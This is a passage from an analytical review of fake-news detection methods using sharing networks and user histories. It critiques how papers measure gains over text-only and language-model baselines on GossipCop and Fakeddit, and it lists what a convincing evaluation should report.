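When Karn and Jensen rewired the trees at random, accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90% for the models they discuss, including GCNFN. This is convincing evidence that rewiring made little difference to the models that started at about 91%. But GCNFN started at 96.1%, so it could have lost up to six points and still stayed above 90%.

They then restored the links and shuffled the features instead, giving each node the features of a random node from anywhere in the collection. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE did no better than guessing. GCN and GNN-CL still got about 80% right, although the features no longer had anything to do with the article or its sharers. Karn and Jensen suspect that these two models were using the size or density of the trees, which differs between true and false articles in this collection. A model can therefore be accurate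 mostly because it has learned how many people shared the typical true story, rather than how news spreads.

The researchers also checked that graph models can use links when the links are informative. They generated two kinds of artificial graph, one in which nearly everyone is connected to everyone else and one shaped like a hub and spokes. When the features were random noise, the graph models could tell the two kinds apart, while the model without links could only guess. When the features were informative, all the models were nearly perfect. These graphs are much easier to tell apart than true and false news, but the test rules out the explanation that the models are unable to learn from structure.

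So a high score on these two collections is very little evidence that a model has learned from the structure of reposts. It may still have learned from who the sharers are. The network without links averages the sharers' numbers with the article's, and in the UPFD data each sharer's numbers summarise their latest 200 tweets. In *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, describing sharers by their tweets instead of by ten facts from their profiles raised a GraphSAGE model's score from 77.4% to 84.6% on political news and from 92.2% to 97.2% on celebrity news.

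### Links between articles

Karn and Jensen tested only links inside one article's repost tree, not links between articles through shared users, so their results don't count against co-sharing.

In the closest test, Jeong and colleagues removed the user links from their hypergraph of articles. The resulting drop in accuracy on celebrity news overstates the value of co-sharing because the remaining links, by time and by name, reduce accuracy there. The model classified 72.2% of the celebrity articles correctly with time links only and 84.5% with name links only, compared with 96.4% for UPFD, which doesn't link articles at all.

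A removal test therefore has to leave no links, rather than worse ones. Jeong and colleagues also didn't shuffle the user links. Shuffling them would have shown whether it matters which articles a person shared or only how many.

### When nobody in the discussion is known

Karnam and colleagues ran the third check on posts from Reddit and GossipCop, with time-ordered splits. Their user graph links two people if one commented on the other's post or replied to the other's comment. People who gather under the same posts therefore end up close together, much as they would in a co-sharing graph. Random walks through this graph produce 128 numbers for each person, which represent that person's history. The model attaches these numbers to the text of everything the person wrote under the post, and a graph neural network combines the whole discussion into one estimate.

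The Reddit collection, Fakeddit, labels each post by the forum it appeared in. Of its 116,639 test posts, 21,397 had no known user, and in 73% at least half the users were unknown. These are the accuracies of the GCN version:

| Known users in the post | Posts | False | Always answering "true" | Without user histories | With histories | With borrowed histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
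| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 21% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 21,397 | 41% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

User histories raised the score by ten points when most users were known. When no users were known, they lowered it by three points, leaving the model only four points better than answering "true" every time. The GAT version also lost three points, and GraphSAGE stayed at 0.69.

The loss probably comes from training. Every user in the training posts has a history, so the model learns to rely on histories. Those histories also come from a graph that includes the discussions the model is learning to judge, which makes them seem more informative than they will be later. In the test, every unknown user is represented by the average of all known users, which never happens in training. Hiding some users' histories during training might teach the model to rely on the text when a history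 is missing.

Posts with no known users are also harder for a model that ignores user histories. Its accuracy drops from 0.83 in the top row to 0.66 in the bottom row, so more than half of the 30-point fall in the next column would have happened anyway. Most of these posts have ten or fewer comments and replies, which leaves little text to work with, and they have a different mix of true and false posts. A table like this is hard to interpret without the text-only column and the proportion of false posts in each row.

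The ten-point gain may come from how the posts are labelled. They come from 22 forums, and, as with the Facebook pages, a model may get the label right just by recognising a forum's regular users. Testing the model on forums left out of its training data would show how much of the 0.93 depends on this.

### Borrowed histories

To help with unknown users, Karnam and colleagues borrow histories from people who reacted to similar posts in a similar way:

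1. For an unknown author, the method finds the training posts with the most similar text (19 of them in the GCN version) and averages their authors' histories.
2. For an unknown commenter, it gathers the comments under those similar posts.
3. It picks the comments that are closest to the new one (72 in the GCN version), taking into account the earlier comments each was answering, and averages the histories of the people who wrote them.

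Matching posts alone raised accuracy on the posts with no known user from 0.63 to 0.67. Matching comments as well raised it to 0.71, and adding the earlier comments raised it to 0.72. The researchers report a gain of 9 to 10 points in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and false posts) over the version with the average stand-in. The gain is 4 to 7 points over the version without histories, which a sensible operator would use for these posts.

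The method's only information about unknown users is what they wrote under this one post, and someone who comments twice can get two different histories. The borrowed history is still useful, but it mainly shows what kind of people took part in similar discussions, which on Fakeddit points to a forum. A text-only model that could look up the same similar posts and their labels might gain as much. Borrowing can also worsen results where real histories exist, as in the middle group, where it lowered the GraphSAGE version's score from 0.90 to 0.88.

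On GossipCop only 16 of the 1,094 test articles had no known user, so Karnam and colleagues left that group out. Of the 838 articles with mostly known users, 39% were false, compared with 82% of the 240 with some known users but no more than half. The difference may be due to regular followers of E! Online, which supplied true stories for this collection. A rule that flags every article as false unless most of its users are known would be right on 717 articles, or 66%, without using the text or anyone's history. Always answering "true" would get 51%. The GCN version with histories scored 0.85 on the 240 articles with fewer known users, only slightly above the 0.82 that calling all of them false would score.

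The researchers' significance test can't show whether the model is better with or without borrowed histories, because it only tests whether the two versions' outputs differ. On GossipCop, it gives very small p-values even though the two versions have the same accuracy to two decimals.

### How common unknown users are

*FR-Detect* (2021), which scores the accounts that post a story by their past record, acknowledges that new users weaken the method, though much less when the article's text is added. It also notes that new users are a small proportion of the people on social media. But old accounts can also be missing from a model's training data. In Fakeddit, 27% of users did not appear in the training posts.

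The real proportion of posts without known users is probably higher than the 18% in Karnam and colleagues' test, because they kept only posts with at least one comment, which excluded 40% of the text posts. Also, when a post has just appeared, the only user linked to it is its author.

Methods for detecting the people who spread misinformation, rather than the stories, have had the same gap. *SMSD* (2026) criticises earlier methods because they were neither designed for nor tested on users with no history. *Transferring Structure Knowledge* (2024) goes further than Karnam and colleagues in one respect. It trains on articles with their repost trees and then tests on articles with the trees completely removed, which imitates the moment of publication. A model can score well on that test only if it has learned something from training with the trees that it can apply to text.

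### Gains over text alone

Papers often describe the advantage over a text-only model as the value of the network, but they don't all add the same thing:

| | What the researchers added to the text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keßler and colleagues, Telegram domains | Links between domains | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Karnam and colleagues, Fakeddit (GraphSAGE) | Histories of comments and replies | 0.81 | 0.87 |
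| Karnam and colleagues, GossipCop (GraphSAGE) | Histories of comments and replies | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, PolitiFact | Sharers, their tweets and the repost tree | 0.765 | 0.846 |
| *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, GossipCop | Sharers, their tweets and the repost tree | 0.858 | 0.972 |

In each of the first three rows, the researchers changed only one thing, and the gain was between 3 and 8 points. In the last two, they added several things at once and gained 8 and 11 points. Only the first row isolates the effect of links, and those links join outlets, not articles.

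Larger gains are a reason to check how the text-only model was run. *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) compares a graph model with a text-only one on German Telegram messages. The graph model scored 0.95 and the text model 0.69 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. The two models' published precision and recall figures can't come from the same test messages, because they imply about 3.5 misleading messages for every factual one in the graph model's test and 3.1 in the text model's. The smallest test sets that fit the figures have 59 messages for the graph model and 74 for the text model, and on a set of 59 the graph model would have made one mistake.

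Kuntur and colleagues link texts that are similar. They report an even bigger lead on one large English collection, where a graph model scored an F1 of 96.8 and logistic regression on the same word counts scored 67.9. But the logistic regression score has a standard deviation of 30 points, so failed runs may explain much of this lead, as they may for their FakeNewsNet result.

### Language models as the opponent

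A simple text classifier is no longer the obvious alternative to a sharing network. Anyone can now ask a language model whether a story is true. Karnam and colleagues did this on Fakeddit with three small models, showing them each post with its comments:

| Accuracy on Fakeddit | All test posts | Posts with no known user |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "true" | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.56 |
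| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| GraphSAGE without user histories | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GraphSAGE with real and borrowed histories | 0.87 | 0.76 |

None of the language models beat a program that always answers "true". Without the comments, they scored even lower, at 0.60 to 0.63 on all posts. However, the graph models had learned what counts as false in this collection from 407,760 labelled posts, while the language models had only a prompt. When a label means "this post appeared in that forum", general knowledge is of limited use. Karnam and colleagues did not test larger current models.

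Lai (2026, *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*) tested four much stronger language models on GossipCop, using only each article's text. Of 1,421 true entertainment stories, GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% fake and DeepSeek-V3.2 17.5%, compared with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These rates mean little without recall, because a model that calls everything real has no false alarms. Lai reports recall only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of 347 false stories. On an even mix of true and false entertainment stories, DeepSeek would be right about 67% of the time. If only 2.2% of items were false, as in the 2017 Twitter test, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Gemini's recall is unknown, but if it matched DeepSeek's, about 54% of Gemini's flags would be correct under the same conditions, compared with 33% for the user-only model in the Twitter test.

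The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and vary between runs. Telling DeepSeek that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment journalism corrected half of its false alarms in a repeat test, with no detectable loss of recall. When Lai reran the original prompt on the 249 stories DeepSeek had wrongly rejected, DeepSeek changed its answer on 94.

DeepSeek's 67% is well below the 85.8% of the simple text classifier in the UPFD comparison, and further below the graph models' scores. But models trained on GossipCop have an unfair advantage because they can learn its quirks, such as what a story from E! Online looks like. Language models have a different unfair advantage because the GossipCop stories date from 2018 or earlier, so their training data may have included which stories were true.

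In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent models from answering from memory by collecting new events each month. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, and people then checked them. Some claims were true, some false and some impossible to settle. The tested models received only evidence dated up to a cutoff, which was three days before the event, the day of the event or three days after it. The researchers also replaced real names with invented ones in both the claims and the evidence. If a model changes its verdict when "Trump" becomes "Wannetta", it was probably relying on something other than the evidence. The best of 22 models scored 72.4%.

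Nobody had shared these claims on social media, so a co-sharing method could not be tested on them. Lai's study has no network model either, and Karnam and colleagues ran only small language models. None of the three studies compares a frontier language model with a sharing network on the same articles. A network that outperforms a weak language model may still add nothing to a strong one. A more useful experiment would give a strong language model both the text and the sharing record, and measure how many more articles it gets right than with the text alone.

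### What a convincing paper should report

- The score of a strong current language model on the same articles, with and without the sharing record. The articles should be newer than the model's training data, and if an operator would let the model search the web, the test should too.
- The score with all links removed but the sharers' descriptions kept, and another with the sharers removed as well.
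- The range of scores over many shuffles in which every user and article keeps its number of shares.
- Results by proportion of known users, counted at the moment of judgement. Each group needs its size, its share of false items and its text-only score.
- Results for outlets or forums that are absent from the training data.
- A paired comparison, which counts the articles that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If a baseline's score varies by tens of points between runs, the authors should find out why before they compare anything with it.

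Most of these tests need no new data. The shuffles and removals reuse articles a researcher already has, and Karn and Jensen ran all of theirs on a laptop graphics card. The language-model comparison is harder because it needs recent articles with both verdicts and sharing records, and most public collections that have both are years old.
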